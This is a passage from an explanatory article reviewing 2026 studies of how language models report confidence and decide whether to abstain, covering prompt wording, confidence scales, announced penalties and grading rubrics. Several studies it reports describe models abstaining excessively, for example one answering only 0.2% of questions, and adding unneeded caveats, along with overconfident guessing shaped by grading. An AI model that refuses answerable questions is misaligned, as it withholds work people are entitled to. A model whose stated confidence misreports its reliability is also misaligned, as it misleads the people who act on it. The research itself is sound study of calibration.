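| Agreement across samples | 7 of 10 answers match | How consistently the model gives the same answer |

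These measures can disagree even when each is measured correctly. If a model is equally likely to write "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy", each version has a low token probability, but the samples agree completely once answers with the same meaning are grouped. If the model has learned a common misconception, it may repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated and token confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, so one measure explained about 2% of the variation in the other. When they averaged confidence within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. A chart of averages can therefore make stated confidence look much more informative than it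 is for judging a single answer.

Another problem is that when a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning largely settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes this saturation and also reports that stated confidence was more closely related to whether a model would keep its answer when later allowed to abstain than to whether the answer was right.

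The stated number is often the only practical choice. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that Anthropic's programming interface doesn't provide token probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4. Sampling ten answers works with any model but costs about ten times as much.

### One answer read in different prompts

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that the result can depend on the prompt in which the token probabilities are read.

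Kim and Kang tested each of five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the grade fixed, and calculated the answer's token confidence twice, once after the bare question and once after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability.

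| Average over 20 combinations | Token confidence after the bare question | Token confidence after the original prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token confidence did when Kim and Kang used the bare question, but worse when they used the original prompt. Token confidence had the same average calibration error with both prompts, but the errors were in opposite directions. It averaged 0.15 after the bare question, which was mostly too low, and 0.73 after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20 combinations.

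Within a typical combination, the calibration errors of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the difference was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. On each criterion, the switch in prompt clearly reversed whether stated or token confidence did better in 8 of the 20 combinations. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed changes at least as big.

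Most of the effect came from an instruction to give only a guess and keep it as short as possible. Adding it to the question raised average token confidence from 0.19 to 0.56 and AUROC from 0.55 to 0.72, while the later request for a probability barely affected AUROC. This is probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a one-word answer improbable even if it's correct. A developer who adds "be brief" to a prompt may therefore need a new confidence threshold, even though the answers haven't become more reliable.

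Stated confidence may be less sensitive to a simple rewording. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 questions, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the two wordings rank the answers similarly, but one could still produce higher scores overall. The correlation would be just as high if one wording added 0.1 to every score.

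### Rating an answer that the user supplies

People also ask models to rate answers that came from somewhere else. Kim and Kang tested this by inserting an answer into the model's reply and having the model write only the probability.

The models' confidence in a correct answer depended on how it was written. Many trivia questions have several accepted answers, such as a full name and a nickname. The models were 11 points more confident in the dataset's main version than in the first alternative on its list. The main version was also the one the models usually wrote themselves, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

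Whether the answer was right mattered less. A correct answer received only 6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two received the same confidence in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. The models could reject answers taken from unrelated questions, which averaged 18% confidence, but plausible mistakes were much harder to spot.

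When a model had got a question wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one. Nobody had told it which answer was its own, so it may simply have repeated its original error. Labels can also have an effect. According to Kim and Kang, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a chat model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Someone who wants a model to check an answer should probably present it as someone else's, and should calibrate the resulting confidence on answers from the same source.

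### Choosing a scale

Most prompts call for a number from 0 to 100, but models use few of the numbers in that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and the three it used most often made up at least 78% of its confidence reports.

| Model | Most common report | Share of all reports | Right when reporting it | Calibration error, 0–100 | Calibration error, 0–20 |
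|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reported certainty on two-thirds of the questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those. A scale from 0 to 20 lowered every model's calibration error by 2 to 4 points and made confidence slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and separated them worst. But a 0–20 scale has steps of five percentage points, so it can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 4% one. Questions about rare events need a finer scale, even if the model uses it badly.

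Moving the ends of the scale did more harm. Dai and Wang told the models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, then converted each report c to a probability:

probability = (c − 60) / (100 − 60)

On this scale, a report of 95 means 87.5% and a report of 90 means 75%. The models mostly chose numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's calibration error doubled to 0.16. With an unusual range of 3 to 38, between 58% and 68% of reports were still multiples of five, although these make up only 7 of the 36 allowed numbers. Qwen3-30B gave a number clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

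Models seem to give these numbers partly because they are common in their training text. In two of the open models, Dai and Wang examined the five most probable tokens at the point where the model states its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five accounted for over 92% of the probability on those five tokens. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* had already found in 2023 that the models of that time gave only multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, and suggested that they were imitating the way people write about confidence.

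A model that reports more distinct confidence values doesn't necessarily give more useful ones. Burleigh had three small commercial models judge 2,100 times whether a student had met a grading criterion and give a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4-nano used 36 different values and had an AUROC of 0.76, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 and had an AUROC of 0.86. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used three values and had an AUROC of 0.68, which was too low for Burleigh's system to use the model's confidence to decide which judgments to pass to a larger model.

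A model can also state its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers models ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and defines each by a ten-point range. A shorter list loses information. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano and used its stated confidence to weight the votes. Simple majority voting got 73.1% right, weighting by a choice of three phrases got 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 got 78.3%. This was a small test of one model, and it compared three phrases with eleven numbers.

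Dai and Wang found that 21 categories worked best for the models, and they compare this with older research on questionnaires, which found that five to seven worked best for people. The comparison is loose because the older research concerned rating scales in general, not confidence in an answer. Dai and Wang also changed only the numbers available for expressing confidence, not the list of possible outcomes, so their study doesn't show whether that list influences models' answers, as it does people's. The models' most common answers are between 90 and 100, far from the 50% that people often give on a yes-or-no form.

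### Before or after the answer

A model can state its confidence before it starts on a question or after it has answered. *CALIBER* points out that these are different probabilities. The first is the chance that the model will solve the question, and the second is the chance that the answer it has written is correct. If a model solves a certain kind of problem six times out of ten, 60% is the right confidence beforehand. Afterwards, 95% may be right for an answer that passes a check and 10% for one that fails.

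Averaged over many questions, though, a well-calibrated model should report the same confidence before and after working through them, because both averages should equal the share of right answers. GPT-4o's two estimates on the chemistry questions differed by 18 points, though its accuracy barely changed. New information from working through the questions can't justify a gap that large, so the prompts must have changed the reported confidence.

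In the newest models tested, confidence stated after answering is usually better than confidence stated before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence as a percentage before and after each answer.

| Model and type of question | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
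|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The biggest gain was Claude's in mathematics, where its confidence beforehand predicted success no better than a coin toss. Gains on factual questions were small, presumably because recalling a fact involves few steps that could reveal a mistake. Kale chose the questions so that no model got more than 65% right, which probably makes these calibration errors larger than in ordinary use.

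Xu and colleagues had found the opposite in three models from 2024. They compared four prompts on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. The calibration errors below, in percentage points, are averages of their published results over the nine groups of questions.

| Prompt | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with its confidence | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
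| Several guesses, each with a probability | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Ten answers and an estimate of how many are right | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| Only an estimate of how many of ten it can answer | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both cover ten questions at once. Leaving out the answers lowered the error in all three models. Much of the improvement came from lower overall confidence, which reduces error on hard questions but increases it on easy ones. On college biology, where Llama 3 got about 90% right, its error rose from 5 points to 17.

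The conflict with Kale's results may come from the prompts as well as the models. Kale asked about one question at a time, and told the model to think about possible failures only when asking before the model answered. Neither study changed only the order. For current models, asking afterwards is better when the answer already exists. Asking beforehand still makes sense for deciding whether a question is worth a long attempt.

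Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people, using data from Moore and Healy (2008) on ten-question quizzes. People and models were both overconfident on hard quizzes and underconfident on easy ones, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty. The people had answered different questions from the models, so the comparison is of patterns rather than scores.

### Several guesses and room to reason

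Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, roughly halved Claude 3 Sonnet's error but hardly affected GPT-4o's. A plausible explanation is that listing alternatives leaves less probability for the first guess, much as people gave first place a lower probability when the form also listed second, third and fourth. Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and both models are now two years old.

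Reasoning step by step before answering can also improve calibration without making confidence more informative. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked models whether one variable directly causes another. In Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, step-by-step reasoning lowered the calibration error of stated confidence on three datasets but did not consistently improve AUROC. None of the five prompt styles tested was best for every model and dataset.

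### Roles, tone and instructions to be cautious

Many system prompts give the model a role, such as an experienced doctor or a careful analyst. Xu and colleagues found that roles changed reported confidence but had little effect on accuracy. All three models they tested reported higher confidence when given the role of an expert than when given the role of a layman.

This result is less surprising given how the prompts were worded. To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues told the model it was an expert or a layman. To measure confidence, they instead described a person called A with that background and asked how many questions A could answer. A lower number for a layman is a sensible reply to that question. Their prompts about gender, race and age are a better test because there they asked the model about itself. Llama 3 and Claude 3 became underconfident in all of these roles, while GPT-4o's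 reported confidence barely differed between them.

The few tests that only assign the model a character have found small effects. In the 2023 study of stated confidence, putting "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" before the prompt made almost no difference to the results. Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, which hardly changed how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A line such as "you are a superforecaster" is unlikely to improve calibration much.

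Some prompts explicitly tell the model to report high or low confidence. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the prompts of SteerConf, a method that asks each question with several levels of caution and combines the reports. The most cautious prompt tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and the least cautious asks for high confidence in the same way. A model that lowers its numbers after reading the cautious prompt has followed an instruction about what to report, so the change is not evidence of greater doubt.

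Text that doesn't mention confidence can also raise it. Zhang and colleagues put praise, criticism or irrelevant sentences before the question, and all three raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its connection with token confidence. Since irrelevant text had the same effect as praise, the models were probably not just responding to flattery. Asking the models to base their stated confidence on their internal probabilities did not significantly strengthen the connection.

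Developers write some of the text around a question, and users may never see it. Kim and Kang report that the standard chat format for Qwen2.5 adds a system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, with no guidance on uncertainty. Llama 3's format adds no system prompt, and Ministral 3's adds a long one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six models and found that putting a question in the chat format increased calibration error by 2.7%, on top of a 13.1% increase from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

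The most useful instruction in these studies is to express caution only where it is warranted. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) told models to hedge when they were uncertain, then used a small program trained on human ratings to convert phrases such as "I think" or "probably" into numbers. The table shows their results for GPT-5 mini on two sets of factual questions, the first much harder than the second.

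| Measure | SimpleQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: calibration error | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, no instruction | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Hedging words, told to hedge when uncertain | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Stated number | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Agreement in meaning across samples | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The instruction improved both measures on both sets of questions, so it did more than lower the model's confidence on every answer. On the easier questions, the hedges were better calibrated than the stated numbers but worse at identifying wrong answers. Part of the improvement in calibration may come from abstentions, because Tao and colleagues left them out when they calculated calibration error, and a model that stops answering the questions it is least sure about will look better calibrated on the rest.

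The number a hedge conveys also depends on who reads it. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 expressions of uncertainty and kept only the ratings close to the average for each level of confidence, which left fewer than 13,000. Even when a model's "probably" is well chosen, one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 85%.

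## Announcing penalties and rewards in a prompt

A prompt can also tell a language model how it will be scored, for instance that a wrong answer loses ten points and "I don't know" loses none. This is like explaining a scoring rule to a person, except that usually nobody pays the model or trains it on the score. The announced scoring could change the model's stated confidence, whether it answers, or both. In tests published in 2026, it hardly changed stated confidence. Models abstained far more when the prompt invited or rewarded "I don't know", but raising the stakes usually made little difference.

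### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put a scoring rule in the system prompt of ten models. A right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The prompt also asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. The test, called RiskEval, used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

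For a penalty of λ, the threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), so these penalties produced thresholds between 9% and 99%. The prompt gave only the points, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves.

Average stated confidence stayed flat on all three sets of questions as the penalty rose. An honest model should behave this way, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But the test was easier than the one people faced in Pittsburgh, where the reported probability determined the chance of winning. In RiskEval the score depended only on the answer, so a model had nothing to gain by misreporting its confidence. RiskEval did not test whether models would hedge if the prompt announced a score for the stated probability.

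The models' decisions to abstain changed just as little with the penalty, and this lowered their scores. To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided each model's average score by 1 + λ. On this scale, always abstaining scores 0, and always being wrong scores close to −1 when the penalty is high. The table covers Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. Its last column gives the score each model would have received if the optimal threshold had been applied to its stated confidence.

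| Model | Average stated confidence | Score from the model's own decisions | Score from applying the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |

GPT-5-mini would have avoided most of its losses by acting on its own stated confidence. But every score in the last column is still negative, so each model would have done even better by abstaining on every question. The threshold helped mainly by turning answers into abstentions, and the remaining answers were still wrong too often. On the easy mathematics problems, where GPT-5-nano was underconfident, applying the threshold slightly lowered its score.

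Wang and colleagues conclude that models almost never abstained, which fits most of the scores, but GPT-5-mini looks like a partial exception. If it had answered every question, its score of −0.537 would mean that it got about 40% right, but its stated confidence and calibration error suggest accuracy nearer 10%. It therefore probably abstained on a fair share of the questions, even if it did so about as often at low penalties as at high ones.

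Telling the model to use this confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing. But the prompts with and without this instruction both asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstaining.

### A reward for saying "I don't know"

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got models to abstain much more often with a three-part prompt. It announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", asked for a confidence between 0 and 1, and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After saying "I don't know", the model also had to give its best guess, which showed whether the answer it had withheld was wrong.

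The main test used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The table shows what GPT-5 mini did with 100 typical questions. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average payoff under +1, −1, +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 45 | 52 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Plain invitation to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 | 0.45 |
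| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 0.34 |
| Abstaining every time | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.40 |

Coverage, the share of questions the model answers, fell from 97% with the question alone to 56.4% with I-CALM, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. The plain invitation cut coverage further, to 29.0%, and Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions with the same invitation. Zong and colleagues call this excessive abstention.

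That is true of Llama. But under I-CALM's payoffs, GPT-5 mini would have earned more with the plain invitation, which mentioned no payoffs, than it did with I-CALM. With I-CALM, it earned less than it would have by always abstaining, because its answers were right 64.5% of the time and the payoffs make answering worthwhile only at 70% or above.

I-CALM made abstention more selective. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. With the plain invitation to abstain, it withheld 88% of the wrong answers and 53% of the right ones. A developer whose users dislike unnecessary refusals might reasonably prefer I-CALM, but that developer would be using different payoffs from those in the prompt.

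A simpler alternative is to ask for confidence without mentioning payoffs and show users only the most confident answers. At the same coverage, this gave GPT-5 mini an error rate of 0.323, better than I-CALM's 0.355. I-CALM did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.322 against 0.330) and clearly better for Llama (0.515 against 0.571).

### What each part of the prompt did

Zong and colleagues removed the three parts of the prompt one at a time. Selectivity, in the last column, is the share of wrong answers that GPT-5 mini withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld, so abstaining at random gives a selectivity of zero.

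| Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Without the five principles | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Without the request for confidence | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The request for confidence had the largest effect on coverage, and it raised coverage while the other two parts lowered it. Without it, the model answered fewer than half as many questions. This may be because a confidence field lets the model answer and report a low confidence, such as 30%, instead of refusing. Whatever the cause, asking for confidence while measuring abstention changes how often the model abstains.

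Each of the five principles also lowered the error rate when used alone in the prompt, from 0.418 with no principles to between 0.365 and 0.395. Even "Treat all topics with respect and humility" had this effect, though it contains no instruction about when to answer.

### The same decision with different payoffs

I-CALM's payoffs look milder than RiskEval's, but they can be converted to the same form. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice has the highest expected payoff. Subtracting 0.4 from I-CALM's payoffs and then dividing by 0.6 gives:

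- right answer: (1 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1
- wrong answer: (−1 − 0.4) / 0.6 = −7/3
- "I don't know": (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0

A penalty of 7/3 sets the threshold at (7/3) / (1 + 7/3) = 0.7, according to the general formula in *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a theoretical paper on this kind of scoring. A model that maximized its expected payoff would therefore make the same choices under I-CALM's rule as under RiskEval's with a penalty of 7/3.

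The conversion also lets us check whether GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs. Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining while keeping 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The prompt in the first row included no payoff for abstaining, so we treat that payoff as zero.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty with zero for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Coverage without the principles | Coverage with the principles |
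|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 1 | 50% | 0.848 | not tested |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.688 | 0.589 |
| 0.4 | 2.33 | 70% | 0.689 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 80% | 0.682 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 90% | 0.648 | 0.605 |

GPT-5 mini's coverage depended much more on whether the prompt mentioned a reward than on the size of the reward. Mentioning a reward of 0.2 lowered coverage by 16 points. Raising the reward to 0.8, which moves the threshold from 60% to 90%, lowered coverage by only another 4 points. When the prompt included the principles, the same increase raised coverage slightly. At a reward of 0.8, without the principles, 40% of the model's answers were wrong.

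Calibration error over all questions, including the best guesses, stayed between 0.12 and 0.13 at all four rewards when the prompt left out the principles. Like RiskEval's results, this suggests that payoffs have little effect on stated confidence, although offsetting changes could also keep calibration error stable.

More extreme penalties and rewards produced the same pattern. With a penalty of 100 and a reward of 0.4, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, but 42.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 41.8% at a penalty of 1. When the prompt offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, abstaining always scored higher, but the model still gave 68% of its correct answers instead of abstaining.

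Multiplying all the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000 made little difference, as it should. This is weak evidence that the model uses the relative sizes of the payoffs, because multiplying them would also make no difference to a model that didn't use them at all.

### Why one prompt worked and the other didn't

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. RiskEval varied only the size of the penalty in a fixed prompt, whereas I-CALM's main result compares a bare question with a prompt that makes several changes at once. When I-CALM changed only the penalty, from 0 to 1 with no reward for abstaining, coverage fell just 3 points, from 0.878 to 0.848, as one would expect from RiskEval's results.

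Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the wording around the payoffs. I-CALM's prompt told the model what to do if it "truly" didn't know and let it give a best guess afterwards, so it could abstain and still answer. RiskEval's prompt listed abstention only as an option in the scoring. In I-CALM, the five principles account for a further 12-point drop in coverage, about 30% of the total drop.

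The reward framing is harder to assess. Adding a reward of 0.4 also raised the threshold from 50% to 70%, so lower coverage could have been a sensible response to the new payoffs. But since the later increases had so little effect, it seems more likely that the model was responding to the mention of a reward.

The choice of questions also matters. On SimpleQA Verified, a much harder set than PopQA, GPT-5 mini with I-CALM still answered 74% of the questions and got 87% of those answers wrong. I-CALM barely changed the error rate there, which is similar to what RiskEval found on Humanity's Last Exam. Penalty size is a less convincing explanation, because RiskEval also tested mild penalties and I-CALM's penalty of 100 did no better than its penalty of 1.

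### Separating the invitation from the threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) varied the invitation to abstain and the threshold separately. The main tests covered twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. The prompt used a rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which states the threshold explicitly and gives an abstention that fraction of the credit for a right answer. Half the prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

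| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, adding one line to the prompt raised the average abstention rate over 500 factual questions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate slightly, with or without the line.

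Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and their rates barely changed with the threshold either. On 40% of the questions, one version of OLMo 3 also made a set of decisions that no fixed belief could justify, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

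Moon also expressed the 75% rule as point penalties, and the models abstained 24% of the time, compared with 20% under the original wording. Under two paraphrases of the rule, they abstained 35% and 10% of the time. Switching from a reward to a penalty changed these models' abstention rate less than paraphrasing the rule did.

The models may have been unable to estimate their chances of being right, so Moon supplied the estimate. Each model saw its own answer with a stated probability that it was correct, such as 80%, and was asked whether to give that answer under a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%. On a measure where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the twelve versions averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt gave only the numbers, without a question or answer. Qwen3-14B could partly apply the rule to a supplied probability, scoring 0.46 with its own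 answer in the prompt, but when no probability was supplied, raising the threshold increased its abstentions by only 3.4 points.

Stronger models respond more to announced penalties, but still not enough. According to Moon, four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. An earlier study by Wu and colleagues also found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty increased. Those models made better decisions when they used separate steps to answer, estimate their confidence and calculate the expected score. RiskEval and I-CALM left models to do all three in a single reply.

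Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also found that the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so abstaining was always the right choice. On questions it had previously solved every time, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2. With a penalty of 1, the rate was 23.5% when the prompt gave only the scoring and 12.8% when it warned that there might be no valid option.

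The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. A right answer earned 4 points, so a model needed only an 11%, 20% or 33% chance of being right, depending on the penalty, for answering to break even. A model that gave an option even a 40% chance should have chosen it at all three penalties.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

Models that ignore the size of a penalty may still use their own confidence when they decide whether to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models use their confidence this way in experiments that announced no payoffs.

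GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and its confidence was measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens, adjusted to match its accuracy. It then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It abstained on 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. In all four models tested, the confidence the model separately stated also helped predict abstention.

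To test whether confidence caused the decision to abstain or only predicted it, Kumaran and colleagues intervened inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They computed the difference in the model's internal activity between questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining and questions where the preference was weak. They then added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, or subtracted it, a technique called activation steering. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

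The intervention clearly changed how often the model abstained, but how much each of the two causes contributed is less certain. The measure of confidence was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstain option. Because the model abstains when the abstain option is more probable, this measure nearly describes the decision itself. The steering direction came from the same comparison, so it may represent a general inclination to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer.

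In the last experiment, the prompt told models to estimate their confidence silently and abstain if it fell below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, although Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. Wording mattered again, as Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time with the prompt used for GPT-4o until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues therefore tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A model can follow a stated threshold to some extent with a suitable prompt, but this result doesn't show how it would respond to an ordinary prompt.

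These findings are compatible with RiskEval, because a model may be more likely to abstain when its confidence is low and still fail to change its cutoff when the penalty changes. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, was only partly selective about when to abstain. When it had the option, it abstained on 29.2% of the factual questions it had previously got wrong and 7.6% of those it had got right.

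### Newer models and a cleaner test

Models released since mid-2026 differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. A prompt that makes one of these models suitably cautious could make another abstain on most questions. However, these results don't show how any one model reacts to a larger penalty. Kim and Jung included Claude Sonnet 5, but at only one penalty. The evidence that models don't respond to the stakes therefore comes mainly from small or older systems, and that finding may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

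A clean test would keep the model, the questions, the amount of reasoning and the sentence offering abstention the same, and change only the payoffs. It would present each confidence threshold in two equivalent forms. For a threshold of 90%, one prompt would assign 1 point to a right answer, −9 to a wrong one and 0 to abstaining, and the other would assign 1, −1 and 0.8. A model that weighs the payoffs should abstain equally often in both versions, and more often than it does at 70%. A third version would offer abstention without mentioning payoffs, to show how often the model abstains when it is only given the option.

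Confidence needs to be measured separately, because asking for it changed how often GPT-5 mini abstained. Researchers could first collect an answer to each question, then ask for confidence in that answer in a new conversation that announces the same payoffs. Because the answer would be fixed, any change in the stated confidence would come from the payoffs. Testing whether models hedge as people do would also require some of these conversations to announce a score for the stated probability itself.

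## Writing a grading rubric

A penalty announced in a prompt affects one conversation, but a grading rubric used in training can change the model. Developers who give a point for every right answer and deduct nothing for wrong ones should expect models that guess. A rubric that gives credit for careful wording can lead the model to add caveats to answers it has good reason to be sure of.

### How a rubric reaches a model

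A grading rubric can distort a model's reported probabilities most directly through training, because grades can serve as rewards. For example, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that any response to a GSM8K mathematics problem without the right number earns zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards and found that the one that counted only right answers produced the most overconfident models.

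Developers compare versions of a model on well-known benchmarks and keep the data and methods that score best, so a benchmark's rubric can also influence a model that never trained on its questions. This effect is plausible but hard to test, because a developer would have to build the model twice, choosing data and methods by a different leaderboard each time.

Finally, a developer can show the model the rubric. This works only if the model uses what it reads, and the prompt experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether models do.

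### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading helps explain why models keep hallucinating, or making confident false statements. The errors begin when a model learns from large amounts of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that reply no credit.

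If a rubric gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, as in an exam without penalties, abstaining is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above zero.

In this invented example, a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest.

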